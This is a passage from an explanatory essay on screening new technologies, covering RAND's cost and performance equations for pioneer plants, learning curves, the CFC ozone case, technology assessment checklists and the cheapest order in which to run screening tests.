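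The researchers also measured performance as a plant's average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, divided by its design output. Financial plans usually assumed 85–95%. Of the 43 plants with data, 22 fell short of 85%, and nearly a quarter did not reach 50%. For a hypothetical $1.6 billion shale oil plant, RAND calculated that a fall from 85% to 50% over the plant's life would raise the necessary selling price from under $40 a barrel to over $60.

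Neither a plant's capacity nor its total cost was related to its performance, which suggests that size alone was not the main difficulty. New technology mattered much more. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of design capacity, while those with at least one averaged 66%. RAND also found that the number of new steps predicted performance better than the share of steps that were new, and that adding the total number of steps did not improve the prediction. This is the expected result for steps run in series if proven steps almost never fail and each new one adds its own risk of stopping the plant.

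### The two equations, with an example

RAND fitted one equation to the cost estimates and another to performance:

Cost ratio = 1.12196 − 0.00297 × PCTNEW − 0.02125 × IMPURITIES − 0.01137 × COMPLEXITY + 0.00111 × INCLUSIVENESS − *k* × DEFINITION

Performance = 85.77 − 9.69 × NEWSTEPS + 0.33 × BALANCE − 4.12 × WASTE − 17.91 × SOLIDS

The cost ratio is the estimated cost divided by the actual cost, so 0.5 means the plant costs twice the estimate. The factor *k* is 0.06361 while the process is still in research and development and 0.04011 once it has reached large-scale demonstration or commercial use. Performance is measured in months 7 to 12, as a percentage of design capacity.

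*Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) demonstrates the equations on a single facility. The last column of the table below applies them to a hypothetical plant that turns straw into liquid fuel, with an early cost estimate of $200 million.

| Variable | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PCTNEW | Percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology with no previous commercial use | 40 |
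| IMPURITIES | Difficulty with impurities during development, from 0 (none) to 5 (major) | 4 |
| COMPLEXITY | Number of linked process steps in the plant | 7 |
| INCLUSIVENESS | Percentage of three items that the estimate includes: land; initial stocks, spare parts and catalysts; staff costs before opening | 33 |
| DEFINITION | Engineering progress, from 1 (complete) to 4 (rough study), plus the average quality of four kinds of site information, from 1 (definitive) to 4 (unused) | 6 |
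| NEWSTEPS | Number of steps with no previous commercial use | 3 |
| BALANCE | Percentage of the heat and material balance equations that rest on data from earlier plants | 30 |
| WASTE | Difficulty with waste handling during development, from 0 to 5 | 3 |
| SOLIDS | 1 if the plant mainly processes or produces solids, otherwise 0 | 1 |

The four kinds of site information are the layout of units on and off the site, soil and water conditions, environmental requirements, and health and safety requirements. Balance equations track the energy and material flowing through each step, and engineers use them to size every piece of equipment.

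The straw plant is still in research and development, so its cost ratio is 1.122 − 0.119 − 0.085 − 0.080 + 0.037 − 0.382, or about 0.49. The plant was estimated at $200 million but should cost roughly $405 million. One of the equation's standard errors (0.083) either side of the ratio gives a range of about $350 million to $490 million.

Suppose the developers then demonstrate the process, investigate the site thoroughly and do much more of the engineering, which lowers DEFINITION to 3. The ratio is now 0.75, so if the final cost is $405 million, their next estimate should be about $305 million. Investors would see the estimate rise by half during planning, and the plant would still cost $100 million more than the new estimate.

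Expected performance is 85.77 − 29.07 + 9.90 − 12.36 − 17.91, or 36% of design capacity. If the business plan assumed 90%, the plant would cost twice as much as planned and produce two fifths of the planned output, so the capital cost per litre would be about five times the plan while output stayed that low.

A second plant could do much better. The same equation predicts 93% for a plant with no new steps, 90% of the balance equations known and a waste rating of 1. But the owners would have to wait for the first plant to run, pass on what its operators had learned, and resist adding improvements.

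RAND's equations account for 83% of the variation in the cost ratio and 90% of the variation in performance. They would probably do worse on new plants, because RAND tried many variables and kept those that best fitted this sample. Companies rated their impurity and waste problems after building the plants, when they knew how things had turned out, but someone assessing a proposal has to guess those ratings. The performance equation also has no upper limit, so an ideal liquids plant would score 119%.

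Merrow and colleagues advised firms to fit similar equations to their own past projects. In *An Application of the Pioneer Plants Study Methodology*, Hess, Merrow and Pei later tried the method on a magnetohydrodynamic power station. It would generate electricity by passing a hot, conducting gas through a magnetic field. They thought the results were reasonable but wanted data from four to six power plant projects before applying the method more widely. For an unfamiliar technology, the equations are more useful for separating high-risk plants from low-risk ones than for setting a budget.

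### Why solids are difficult

The 15 solids plants in the 1981 study averaged 49% of design capacity, compared with 84% for plants that handled liquids and gases. Merrow (1986), in *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, found that newer solids plants did no better than older ones. The main causes of the poor performance were physical and mechanical problems, such as abrasion and trouble moving materials, rather than the chemistry that researchers tend to study.

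Bell (2005), in *Challenges in the scale-up of particulate processes*, draws on experience at the chemical company DuPont to explain why processes that handle powders are hard to scale up. A powder in a silo can lock together like a solid, then trap air on its way out and run like a liquid. Its behaviour may depend on its whole history since it formed. An efficient crystalliser is useless if its crystals crumble in the next machine. Because each step depends on the one before, operators often have to get the steps working one at a time, although their schedules assume they can fix several new steps at once.

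Later plants performed better, possibly because the mix of plants had changed. Bell reports that plants fed with raw solids reached less than 40% of capacity by the end of their first year in RAND's data from the early 1980s. The figure was 77% in a database of 508 plants from 1996–98, but he adds that these later plants may have contained less new technology.

Hess (1985) concluded in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* that innovative plants typically need four or five years to fix basic performance problems, but start-up plans in the 1981 sample allowed three and a half months on average.

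A pilot plant should reveal some of these problems earlier, but the evidence is mixed. The 1981 study found no relationship between pilot facilities and later costs or performance, although missing data limited that part of the analysis. According to Bell, Merrow later strongly recommended large pilot plants that link all the steps and use the same components as the final plant. A small or partial pilot can mislead because laboratory staff dry samples on trays and carry them by hand, which avoids the steps that later clog. Bell thinks companies skip pilots because they don't know the research, because engineers believe they can beat the average, or because a competitor might reach the market first. Only the last is a good reason, and even then a long, expensive start-up can cancel the time saved.

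### Northvolt

The Swedish battery maker Northvolt failed at this stage even though other companies were already mass-producing lithium-ion cells. Two former Tesla executives founded it in 2016, and it raised about $15 billion in investment, loans and public money to make the cells for electric vehicles. It had a pilot line in Västerås and large orders from carmakers. Its first big factory, in Skellefteå, assembled its first cell in December 2021.

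The factory had a nominal capacity of 16 gigawatt-hours a year, enough for about 267,000 cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries. In 2023 it produced less than 1% of that, enough for fewer than 2,700 cars.

Low yield was only part of Northvolt's problem. A factory's output as a share of its capacity is the fraction of time the line runs, times its speed relative to the design speed, times its yield. Established cell makers generally expect yields above 90%. If Northvolt's line had run at full speed all year with a yield of only 10%, it would still have reached 10% of capacity. Output would fall to 1% if all three factors were about 22% (0.22³ ≈ 0.01). Some of the equipment may not have been ready to run.

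BMW cancelled a €2 billion order with Northvolt in June 2024. That November, Northvolt sought bankruptcy protection in the United States, with $5.8 billion of debt and about $30 million in cash, and in March 2025 it filed for bankruptcy in Sweden. Before its first factory worked, it had started making its own cathode material and had begun or planned factories in Gothenburg, Germany and Canada. Bell quotes Merrow's warning that it is "extremely imprudent" to start designing a second commercial plant before the first is proven.

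RAND's performance equation would probably have missed this failure. Asian companies already used all the main steps, so an assessor could have entered no new steps, 90% of the balance equations known, a waste rating of 2 and a 1 for solids, which gives 89%. Entering zero for the balance equations, on the grounds that competitors would not share their data, still gives 60%. Battery factories are unlike the continuous chemical plants in RAND's sample, but the equation also has the more general weakness of treating a step as proven if anyone has used it commercially. Northvolt had to teach a new workforce to run thousands of unfamiliar machines. RAND recorded whether each plant was its company's first experience with the technology. Such plants tended to perform worse, but the variable added too little to be included in the final equation. An assessor judging a newcomer should ask who has run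 the process before and whether those people will be in the factory.

### Learning curves

A product that is too expensive today may become cheaper as its makers gain experience. The usual formula is

*C*(*x*) = *C*₁ × *x*^(−*b*), with a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−*b*)

where *C*(*x*) is the cost of the *x*th unit and *C*₁ is the cost of the first. At a learning rate of 20%, *b* is 0.322, and a device that costs $1,000 now will cost $800 when cumulative production has doubled, $640 when it has doubled again and $512 after a third doubling.

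Hess found learning rates between 5% and 40%, most often between 20% and 30%. The range matters enormously over a long period, as the growth in cumulative production needed to cut costs by 90% shows:

| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Growth in cumulative production |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.9 | 3.8 million times |
| 20% | 10.3 | 1,277 times |
| 30% | 6.5 | 88 times |
| 40% | 4.5 | 23 times |

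Someone has to pay the difference between the product's cost and its market price until the two meet. Economists call the total the learning investment. Suppose a company has made 1,000 devices, the latest costs $1,000 to make, and customers will pay $500. At a 20% learning rate, the company has to make about 7,600 more and lose roughly $1.1 million before it breaks even. At 10%, it has to make about 95,000 more and lose $7.9 million. A promoter who assumes 20% without evidence may be asking for about a seventh of the money the project needs.

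Large plants can require very large investments. *Emerging clean technologies* (2024) estimates that removing carbon dioxide from the air with liquid chemicals costs about $483 a tonne. Lowering that to $200 would take about $163 billion and enough plants to capture roughly 160 million tonnes a year. The popular target of $100 is probably unattainable with this method, according to the paper.

If the first plant costs twice its estimate, a learning curve drawn from the estimate will be too low from the beginning. Merrow and colleagues warned against assuming that the capital cost of synthetic fuel plants would fall much, and thought the gains from better performance might stop after the second or third plant.

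### Would this question have rejected solar cells?

The main objection to a cost test is that it would have rejected solar power. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954. In 1976 solar panels cost about $106 per watt in 2019 dollars, so the panels for a 4-kilowatt roof would have cost $424,000. By 2019 the price was $0.38 per watt, or about $1,500 for the same roof. Cumulative production had doubled about 21 times, which implies a learning rate (the average fall in price with each doubling) of about 24%.

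Companies had little reason to wait. RAND found that chemical and oil firms often demanded after-tax returns of 25–40% from plants with unproven technology, to allow for cost overruns and poor performance. At a 30% required return, a dollar of profit ten years away is worth seven cents today, so a firm using that rate would have given almost no weight to the markets of the 1990s, let alone those of 2019. Much of the progress depended on buyers who accepted high prices, such as space agencies, and later on Japanese and German subsidies and Chinese manufacturers.

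An electricity company choosing what to build in 1976 was right to reject solar panels. The same test would have produced a false rejection only if a research funder had used it to end work on them. Solar cells, like the famous wrong verdicts on flight and rockets, are not evidence of how often such mistakes happen, and many other expensive technologies stayed expensive.

Several kinds of evidence could have helped to distinguish solar cells from those technologies in advance. One is the cost of the inputs, because learning in the factory can't bring the price below it. Silicon comes from quartz, which is abundant, so the price of solar panels could fall a long way. The price of synthetic methane made from captured carbon dioxide has much less room to fall. *Tech I'm skeptical of and why*, an essay that compares the final costs of products with their raw material costs, puts it at $1.03 per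 kilogram, about six times the price of natural gas, even with hydrogen at $1 per kilogram and carbon dioxide at $100 a tonne. At those optimistic prices, the hydrogen and carbon dioxide alone would cost about $0.78. But cheap inputs show only that a price has room to fall. Fusion fuel is a tiny part of the cost of a fusion power station, and its price is almost no guide to the cost of the magnets.

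Manufacturing experience also costs less to gain when a product comes in small units. By 1976 the world had produced only about 0.3 megawatts of solar panels, so doubling that total would have cost around $32 million in 2019 dollars. For a technology that comes only in large plants, a single doubling can require another plant costing hundreds of millions.

An assessor can also look for customers who will pay the current price. Solar cells, for example, powered satellites from 1958 and later powered navigation buoys and remote telephone equipment, which would otherwise have needed repeated battery replacements. Sales in such niches fund part of the learning investment and show that the product works for somebody. A technology that nobody will buy until its price falls by 90% needs subsidy until then.

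The most direct evidence that costs will keep falling is a measured fall over several doublings of cumulative production, and an engineering explanation of where the next savings will come from. The measurements should cover production costs as well as prices, since a company can cut prices by selling at a loss. In the 1970s, a US government solar programme developed a standard method for calculating the price a hypothetical manufacturer would need to charge to earn a given return. The method let reviewers examine each assumed saving separately.

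In 1976, this evidence could have justified paying for three more doublings, about 2.1 megawatts of panels, though it could not have guaranteed that solar power would become cheap. The panels would have cost at most $223 million in 2019 dollars, even if the price had not fallen. The funder would then have had a measured learning rate to guide its next decision.

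## What side effects will it have?

Mass production multiplies any harm a product does. The harm may be hard to foresee, because it can appear years later or affect people who never used the product. Assessors look for such effects by tracing them step by step or by working through a list of questions about values and power.

### MITRE's seven steps

In 1971, MITRE delivered a technology assessment method to the White House. Martin Jones coordinated the work and wrote the method, while his colleagues tried it out on car emissions, computer networks, industrial enzymes, sea farming and water pollution. *Technology Assessment* (Craig, 1973) reprints the method's seven steps and the tasks under each. The table below shows them alongside the computer network study from *A Technology Assessment Methodology* (O'Neill, 1971).

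| Step | What the analysts do | What O'Neill did for computer networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the task | Set the breadth, depth and ground rules | Chose the United States from 1965 to 1985 and left out secret and proprietary information |
| 2. Describe the technologies | Cover the main technology, those that support it and those that compete with it | Described shared computers, communication lines and microfilm |
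| 3. State assumptions about society | Identify non-technical factors that will influence its use | Considered national policy, citizens' values, incomes and law |
| 4. Identify impact areas | Find the parts of society it will affect most | Listed effects on values, environment, population, economy, society and institutions |
| 5. Make a first impact analysis | Trace how the technology produces its effects | Compiled 70 projected impacts and examined privacy more closely |
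| 6. Identify possible actions | Develop ways to get the most public benefit | Proposed monitoring, research, laws and education |
| 7. Complete the analysis | Work out how each action would change the impacts | Compared impacts with and without the actions |

The analysts use checklists to carry out the steps. For each impact, they record which group it affects and how, how far anyone can control it, and its likelihood, timing, size, duration, spread and source. They judge each possible action on nine criteria, including its cost to the sponsor, its cost to everyone else, and the institutions that might obstruct it.

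Analysts can estimate what an action would achieve by recording the impacts with and without it. Suppose computerised records would expose 10 people in every 1,000 to misuse of their data each year, and a law on access would reduce that to 2. The law would prevent 8 cases per 1,000 people a year, which a legislator can compare with its cost.

O'Neill concluded that citizens should expect serious abuse of their rights without adequate safeguards for privacy and security. He recommended technical and legal solutions three years before Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974. That was a good warning from a study that took only six person-months. But O'Neill took his 70 impacts from a dozen published sources, so he organised other people's concerns rather than discovering new ones. MITRE ran the pilot studies only to develop the method, and O'Neill told readers not to base policy on them.

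### Impact scenarios

Jones (1972), in *Generating Social Impact Scenarios*, made the fifth step more precise. An impact scenario is a diagram of events in which each link carries four pieces of information:

- **Probability:** how likely the earlier event is to produce the later one, from 0.1 to 1.0.
- **Direction:** whether it increases or decreases the later one.
- **Magnitude:** whether the effect is strong, moderate or weak.
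- **Timing:** whether it takes up to 12 months, 13–24, 25–36, or longer.

Jones applied this to a proposal to raise the compulsory retirement age for US federal employees from 70 to 75. More people over 65 would keep working, and fewer would move to Florida and the Far West. Some of those who stayed in northern cities would have breathing problems, which might increase the pressure to clean up the air. The plus and minus signs in his diagram show only whether something rises or falls, not whether the change is good. Because the diagram shows every link, a critic can dispute one without rejecting the rest.

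A simpler example from Jones, which has no probabilities, leads from man-made fabrics to city finances in six links:

1. Clothing manufacturers use less cotton.
2. Sales of US cotton fall.
3. Unskilled Black workers in southern cotton fields lose jobs.
4. More Black southerners move to northern cities.
5. Welfare costs in those cities rise sharply.
6. The cities fall into financial crisis.

Jones then added three more events, ending with the election of Black officials in northern cities. He presented the chain as history, but it leaves out other causes. Mechanical pickers also eliminated jobs in the cotton fields, and the large migration north had begun by the 1910s, decades before nylon went on sale. A chain like this can seem convincing because it shows only one cause for each event.

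Someone making this forecast in advance would have had to multiply the probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the previous event had happened. The table below uses illustrative values:

| Probability of each link | All six links | All nine links |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 63% |
| 90% | 53% | 39% |
| 80% | 26% | 13% |
| 70% | 12% | 4% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Even if every link is 90% likely, the full chain to city finances is only slightly more likely than not to happen. At 70% per link, it probably won't happen. An assessor should be suspicious of a long story in which each step merely sounds plausible, whether it ends in disaster or great benefits.

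The result is the probability of the whole chain. The last event is more likely than that, because cities can also run out of money for other reasons. If a city already had a 20% chance of a crisis, an independent chain with a 12% chance would raise the total to about 30% (1 − 0.88 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30), so the technology would add nearly ten percentage points.

Side effects can be likely overall even when each chain of events that could cause them is unlikely. If a technology could cause harm through 20 independent chains, each with a 12% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 92% (1 − 0.88²⁰). An assessor can then be fairly confident that something will go wrong without knowing what, which is a good reason to keep monitoring a technology after approving it.

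Jones knew that his diagrams were too simple. He thought a realistic one might need 50 or 100 interactions, including effects that run in both directions, and that analysts should draw several versions with different probabilities. The numbers are also hard to get, especially for values and institutions, so he accepted expert opinion where it was more relevant than old data.

Jones's own forecasting example shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of method. He asked what share of US physicians would use computer diagnosis by 1985, and illustrated five methods with hypothetical evidence that always led to 65%. For trend extrapolation, he supposed that the share had risen from 4% to 27% in 15 years. Extending that rise in a straight line for another 15 years gives 50%, not 65%. A constant growth rate gives an impossible 182%, and an S-shaped logistic curve gives about 77%.

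### GAO's policy options

The 2021 edition of GAO's handbook reduces the design of an assessment to three stages: determine the scope, develop an initial design, and carry it out. Teams revise earlier decisions as they learn more. MITRE's tools remain in an appendix, which recommends checklists for finding possible impacts and "relevance trees" for tracing chains of cause and effect.

Jones's scenarios cover only the consequences, but a GAO team may also develop policy options, which are actions that legislators, agencies, companies or standards bodies could take. The team first states a policy objective, then gathers evidence, identifies options and compares them. It may consider their cost, legal implications, ease of implementation, effects on different groups and possible unintended consequences. A subsidy for efficient sprinklers, for example, might lead farmers to irrigate more land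 and so save no water.

MITRE had already included possible actions in its sixth step. GAO's approach differs mainly in that its teams describe the opportunities and drawbacks of each option without ranking the options overall. This leaves the choice between, say, lower costs and cleaner water to elected officials. Readers who want to know whether to proceed may find the lack of a ranking frustrating.

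The policy objective can also rule out some options in advance. GAO requires an objective that does not favour a single course of action. Yet in its assessment of 5G mobile networks, the objective was to achieve the networks' expected capabilities and uses. That objective allows many policies but excludes doing without 5G.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) passed sensible safety tests and later damaged the ozone layer. Early refrigerators used toxic, corrosive or flammable gases, and a leak could injure or kill people at home. Thomas Midgley and the chemist Albert Henne, who worked for General Motors, looked for a safer refrigerant. According to Invention & Technology, they tested each candidate's boiling point, flammability, toxicity and other physical properties. Dichlorodifluoromethane, or CFC-12, had a suitable boiling point, did not burn and was not poisonous.

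Midgley's refrigerant may have escaped a false rejection by luck. Salem Press reports that he had several bottles of an ingredient, only one of which was pure. His team happened to use that one first, and the resulting gas did not harm the test animals. The impure bottles would have produced toxic gases along with the refrigerant, and the chemists could easily have concluded that the refrigerant itself was toxic.

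The US Bureau of Mines then studied the gas at Midgley's suggestion (Sayers, Yant and colleagues, 1930, *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*). Sayers and colleagues expected refrigerators and air conditioning to expose the public widely, and thought this justified attention to the health hazards. *Toxicity Of Dichlorotetrafluoroethane* (Yant, 1932) described the toxicity of CFC-12 as "remarkably low".

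Underwriters' Laboratories, a product safety organisation, also designed a test for the new refrigerants. *Fluorocarbon Toxicity* describes how its staff exposed groups of 12 guinea pigs to different concentrations. They removed three animals at a time, if still alive, after five minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, then observed them or examined their organs over the next two to ten days. This was a reasonable way to find out how a leak would affect a householder, a repairer or a firefighter, but it could not show what the gas would do after it left the building.

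The answer came from two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who published it in 1974. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere and do not wash out in rain, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms, which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

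The chlorine atom is free again after the second step, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. CFC-12's stability made it safe in a kitchen but also allowed it to do harm 20 kilometres up.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but by the mid-1980s growth in other uses had cancelled much of the reduction. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Molina and Rowland had not predicted this "ozone hole", which depends on further reactions on the surfaces of polar cloud particles. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They later strengthened the agreement to a near-total phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere. Scientists expect Antarctic ozone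 to return to its 1980 level around the 2060s. Some of the replacement gases turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and countries agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

### Why scale decides the harm

A simple calculation shows why a gas that is harmless in small quantities can become a global problem. Let *E* be the amount emitted each year and *τ* the average time it survives in the atmosphere. Each year people add *E*, and natural processes remove the existing stock divided by *τ*. If *E* stays constant and the stock starts at zero, then after *t* years

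stock = *E* × *τ* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

CFC-12 lasts about 100 years, and in the mid-1970s the world was releasing roughly 400,000 tonnes a year. The table below compares 50 years at that rate with a much smaller industry and with a gas that breaks down quickly:

| Emissions per year | Lifetime | Stock after 50 years | Left 50 years after emissions stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tonnes | 100 years | 19,700 tonnes | 11,900 tonnes |
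| 400,000 tonnes | 1 year | 400,000 tonnes | Almost none |
| 400,000 tonnes | 100 years | 15.7 million tonnes | 9.5 million tonnes |

The largest stock would make up about 730 parts per trillion of the atmosphere. Each CFC-12 molecule contains two chlorine atoms, so it would carry about 1,460 parts per trillion of chlorine, more than twice the roughly 600 that natural sources supply. The industry that emitted 500 tonnes a year would add less than 2. It would be selling the same gas, with the same toxicity results, but its effect on ozone would be negligible. (The real concentration peaked at about 540 parts per trillion in the early 2000s, because emissions grew gradually and then fell.)

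The formula also shows why small cuts are not enough for a long-lived gas. Nature removes about 157,000 tonnes a year from a stock of 15.7 million tonnes, so the stock would still grow if emissions were halved to 200,000 tonnes a year. Holding the stock steady would require a cut of about 61%. If emissions stopped completely, the stock would take 69 years to halve (100 × ln 2).

An assessor in 1930 could not have predicted that CFCs would damage ozone, because nobody knew the chemistry. But chemists knew that the gas was very stable, and could have worked out that it would accumulate. Approving it for refrigerators was still reasonable, given the alternatives. The approval could have required a new review of where the gas was going once production reached a set level. By 1974 spray cans, which release everything they contain, had become a major use, and industries depended on CFCs. This is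 an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects.

### Lists about values and power

Participants in the Megatechnology conferences of 1993 and 1994 compiled the *78 Reasonable Questions to Ask About Any Technology*, which appear in *Turning Away from Technology*. One of them, "Where must it go when it's broken or obsolete?", would have been a good one to ask about a refrigerator full of CFC-12. The critics who wrote such lists thought engineers and economists left out too much.

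Wendell Berry, a farmer and writer in Kentucky, wrote one of the shortest. In 1987 Berry, in *Why I Am not Going To Buy A Computer*, set nine standards for any new tool he used in his own work:

1. It costs less than the old one.
2. It is no bigger.
3. It does clearly better work.
4. It uses less energy.
5. It runs on solar energy if possible, including muscle power.
6. An ordinary person with the right tools can repair it.
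7. People can buy and repair it close to home.
8. It comes from a small independent shop that will also maintain it.
9. It does not displace or disrupt anything good, including family and community relationships.

Berry wrote by hand in daylight, and his wife criticised his drafts and typed them on a 1956 typewriter. A computer would have cost more, used electricity from strip-mined coal and, he thought, ended a working partnership he valued. He still had no computer three decades later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Wendell Berry is still not going to buy a computer*.

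Since a tool has to meet nearly all of these standards, almost every tool fails. This suits Berry, who loses little if he wrongly rejects a tool because he can keep using his pencil. A government that applied the same standards to everyone would cause much greater losses when it wrongly rejected one.

The physicist Ursula Franklin focused more on public projects. *Ursula Franklin's tech project checklist*, a blog post, quotes seven points from lectures she gave in the late 1980s. She asked whether a project promotes justice, restores give and take between people, puts people before machines, conserves rather than wastes, and can be reversed. She also distinguished divisible benefits, such as a tomato crop that gardeners share among themselves, from indivisible ones, such as cleaner air, which also reach people who did nothing to help.

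Franklin's remaining question is whether a strategy maximises gain or minimises disaster. Suppose one project has a 90% chance of gaining $100 million and a 10% chance of losing $500 million, while another is certain to gain $30 million. The first has the higher expected gain, $40 million, but the second cannot end in disaster. Two assessors could agree on these figures and still choose differently. Franklin also prefers reversible steps, and CFC-12 would have done badly on that point. This preference has a practical basis, since she observed that most projects do not work out as planned.

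The 78 Megatechnology questions cover a much wider range, under nine headings: ecological, social, practical, moral, ethical, vocational, metaphysical, political and aesthetic. Some can be answered by measurement alone, such as how much noise a technology makes or how expensive it is. Others concern power, such as whether a technology creates a knowledge elite or needs military protection, or metaphysics, such as whether it expresses love.

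The case for these lists is that technologies change who holds power and how people live, and an assessor who considers only energy, cost and toxicity will miss this. Asking the questions takes little time, and even a vague one can prompt a useful investigation. Leaving them out is also a value judgment, as when an analyst counts the hours a machine saves but not the jobs it destroys.

The main objection is that two competent assessors may give opposite answers to the same question, and nobody can show which is right. When Harper's Magazine reprinted Berry's essay, Nathaniel Borenstein wrote that a quill pen met Berry's standards better than Berry's typewriter did. The pen was cheaper, smaller and easier to repair, and whether it did "better" work was a matter of opinion. Berry replied that Borenstein could hardly believe this if he bothered to campaign for better environmental laws. The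 reply makes a fair point about Borenstein's consistency, but it doesn't give two assessors a way to agree on whether a tool is better.

Another reader, Toby Koosman, objected to arrangements that rely on the traditional subservience of wives and servants. Berry answered that his wife might like the work and find meaning in it. The exchange shows a problem with his ninth standard, because people disagree about which existing relationships are good and the standard favours whatever already exists. The Megatechnology list is also biased. Its introduction calls the questions tools for "dismantling the megamachine", so the verdict was largely settled before anyone answered them.

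An organisation can measure how serious the problem of disagreement is by having two people answer the same yes-or-no questions separately. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If both say yes half the time, they will agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 60%, kappa is only 0.2, which is far too low for a question that can stop a proposal. If they agree on 95%, kappa is 0.9.

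Assessors can often make a disputed question more useful by separating a technology's effect from the judgement of whether that effect is acceptable. "Does it concentrate or equalize power?" could become "How many companies can supply it, and who can switch it off?" Two people should be able to agree on those answers, even if they disagree about how much concentration is acceptable. To assess effects on the meaning of work, assessors could survey workers before and after a trial. "Does it express love?" probably can't be reworked in this way, and an assessor should not use it to reject a technology.

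## In what order should the questions be asked?

A proposal has to pass all four screening questions. If the tests are reliable and independent, their order doesn't change which proposals pass, but it does affect how much an assessor spends on the ones that fail. An agency that builds prototypes before doing any energy calculations will pay for prototypes of perpetual motion machines that the calculations would have ruled out.

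### Cheapest rejection first

Suppose a test costs *c*, a proposal passes it with probability *p*, and the assessor stops at the first failure. Average spending is lowest when the tests run in increasing order of

*c*/(1 − *p*)

This ratio is the cost per rejection. For example, a test that costs 5 and rejects one proposal in five costs 25 per rejection.

Mitten published the rule in 1960. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) also credits Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969), who reached it independently in other contexts. The proof compares two neighbouring tests, A and B:

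1. Let *R* be the probability that a proposal gets as far as this pair.
2. With A first, the pair costs *R*(*c*A + *p*A*c*B) on average, because the assessor pays for B only if the proposal passes A. With B first, it costs *R*(*c*B + *p*B*c*A).
3. Swapping A and B changes no other cost. The earlier tests are already over, and the proposal goes on to the later ones with probability *Rp*A*p*B either way.
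4. Putting A first is therefore cheaper when *c*A + *p*A*c*B < *c*B + *p*B*c*A. Rearranging gives *c*A/(1 − *p*A) < *c*B/(1 − *p*B).

If a test comes immediately before one with a lower ratio, swapping the two saves money. Repeating such swaps sorts the tests from lowest ratio to highest, so no other order can be cheaper.

The table below applies the rule to four tests with illustrative costs and pass rates:

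| Test | Cost | Chance of passing | Cost per rejection | Share of proposals that reach it | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics calculation | 1 | 50% | 2 | 100% | 1 |
| Desk study of side effects | 5 | 80% | 25 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Prototype | 100 | 30% | 143 | 40% | 40 |
| Pilot plant | 1,000 | 50% | 2,000 | 12% | 120 |

The total is 163.5 per proposal. Leaving side effects to the end, as in the usual list, raises the total to about 201, because the assessor then builds prototypes and pilot plants for proposals that a cheap study would have stopped. Running all four tests in reverse order raises it to about 1,051. In every case, 6% of proposals pass.

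The pass rates are guesses, but only a large error would change the order, because each ratio in the table is more than five times the one before it. The desk study would belong after the prototype only if it stopped fewer than 3.5% of proposals or cost more than about 29. A fuller study with interviews and site visits might cost 60, which would give it a ratio of 300 and put it between the prototype and the pilot plant.

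A failed test does not always end a project. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, extends the problem to factory inspections in which workers can repair an item that fails. Developers tend to redesign a failed prototype instead of abandoning it, so the 70% failure rate in the table may overstate how many proposals the prototype test eliminates.

### When one answer changes another

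The tests are seldom independent. A working prototype shows what the product contains and what waste it leaves, which makes a study of side effects more informative. Suppose the desk study in the example would stop 20% of proposals before the prototype but 40% after it. Moving the study to just before the pilot plant cuts average spending from 163.5 to about 142. Doing it at both points cuts spending to about 134, provided the later study stops every proposal the early one would have stopped.

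Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when tests depend on one another, so no known method stays fast as the number of tests grows. Four questions, however, have only 24 possible orders, which a spreadsheet can compare. Estimating how much one answer depends on another is much harder.

Practical constraints also affect the order. Engineers can't design a pilot plant until they have a process that works on a small scale. Some tests are cheaper when done together. For example, a team that has travelled to a wind turbine can measure its noise and its output on the same visit. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) analyses such cases. When delay would do great harm, it can be worth running tests at the same time or even out of order. In 2020 governments paid manufacturers to produce COVID-19 vaccines before trials had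 shown that they worked, because waiting would have done far more harm than wasting some doses.

A more serious problem is that a test can do harm. The assessor can add the expected harm to *c*, but that treats damage to outsiders as one of the assessor's own expenses. If the damage is irreversible, as it could be if a released organism spreads by itself, the test is already a small deployment. Someone then has to study the test's side effects before running it, regardless of the ratios.

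### Gates and knowledge points

Large companies deal with the dependence between questions by asking them several times, in increasing depth. In gated development, a project has to pass a management review, or gate, before it gets the money for its next phase. GAO's *Stronger Practices Needed to Improve DOD Technology Transition Processes* (2006) describes three gates at 3M, four at Boeing and five at Motorola. The table below summarises what the three companies' managers generally expected to see:

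| Subject | Explore | Develop | Transition to a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Promise | High confidence that it will work | A prototype that works in its operational environment |
| Scaling up | Possible approaches | A chosen approach | Evidence that it can reach a practical size |
| Cost, benefit and risk | A list of the main issues | Figures | A good understanding |
| Customer within the company | Possible products | A product team that agrees it will meet its needs | A product team that agrees it is ready |

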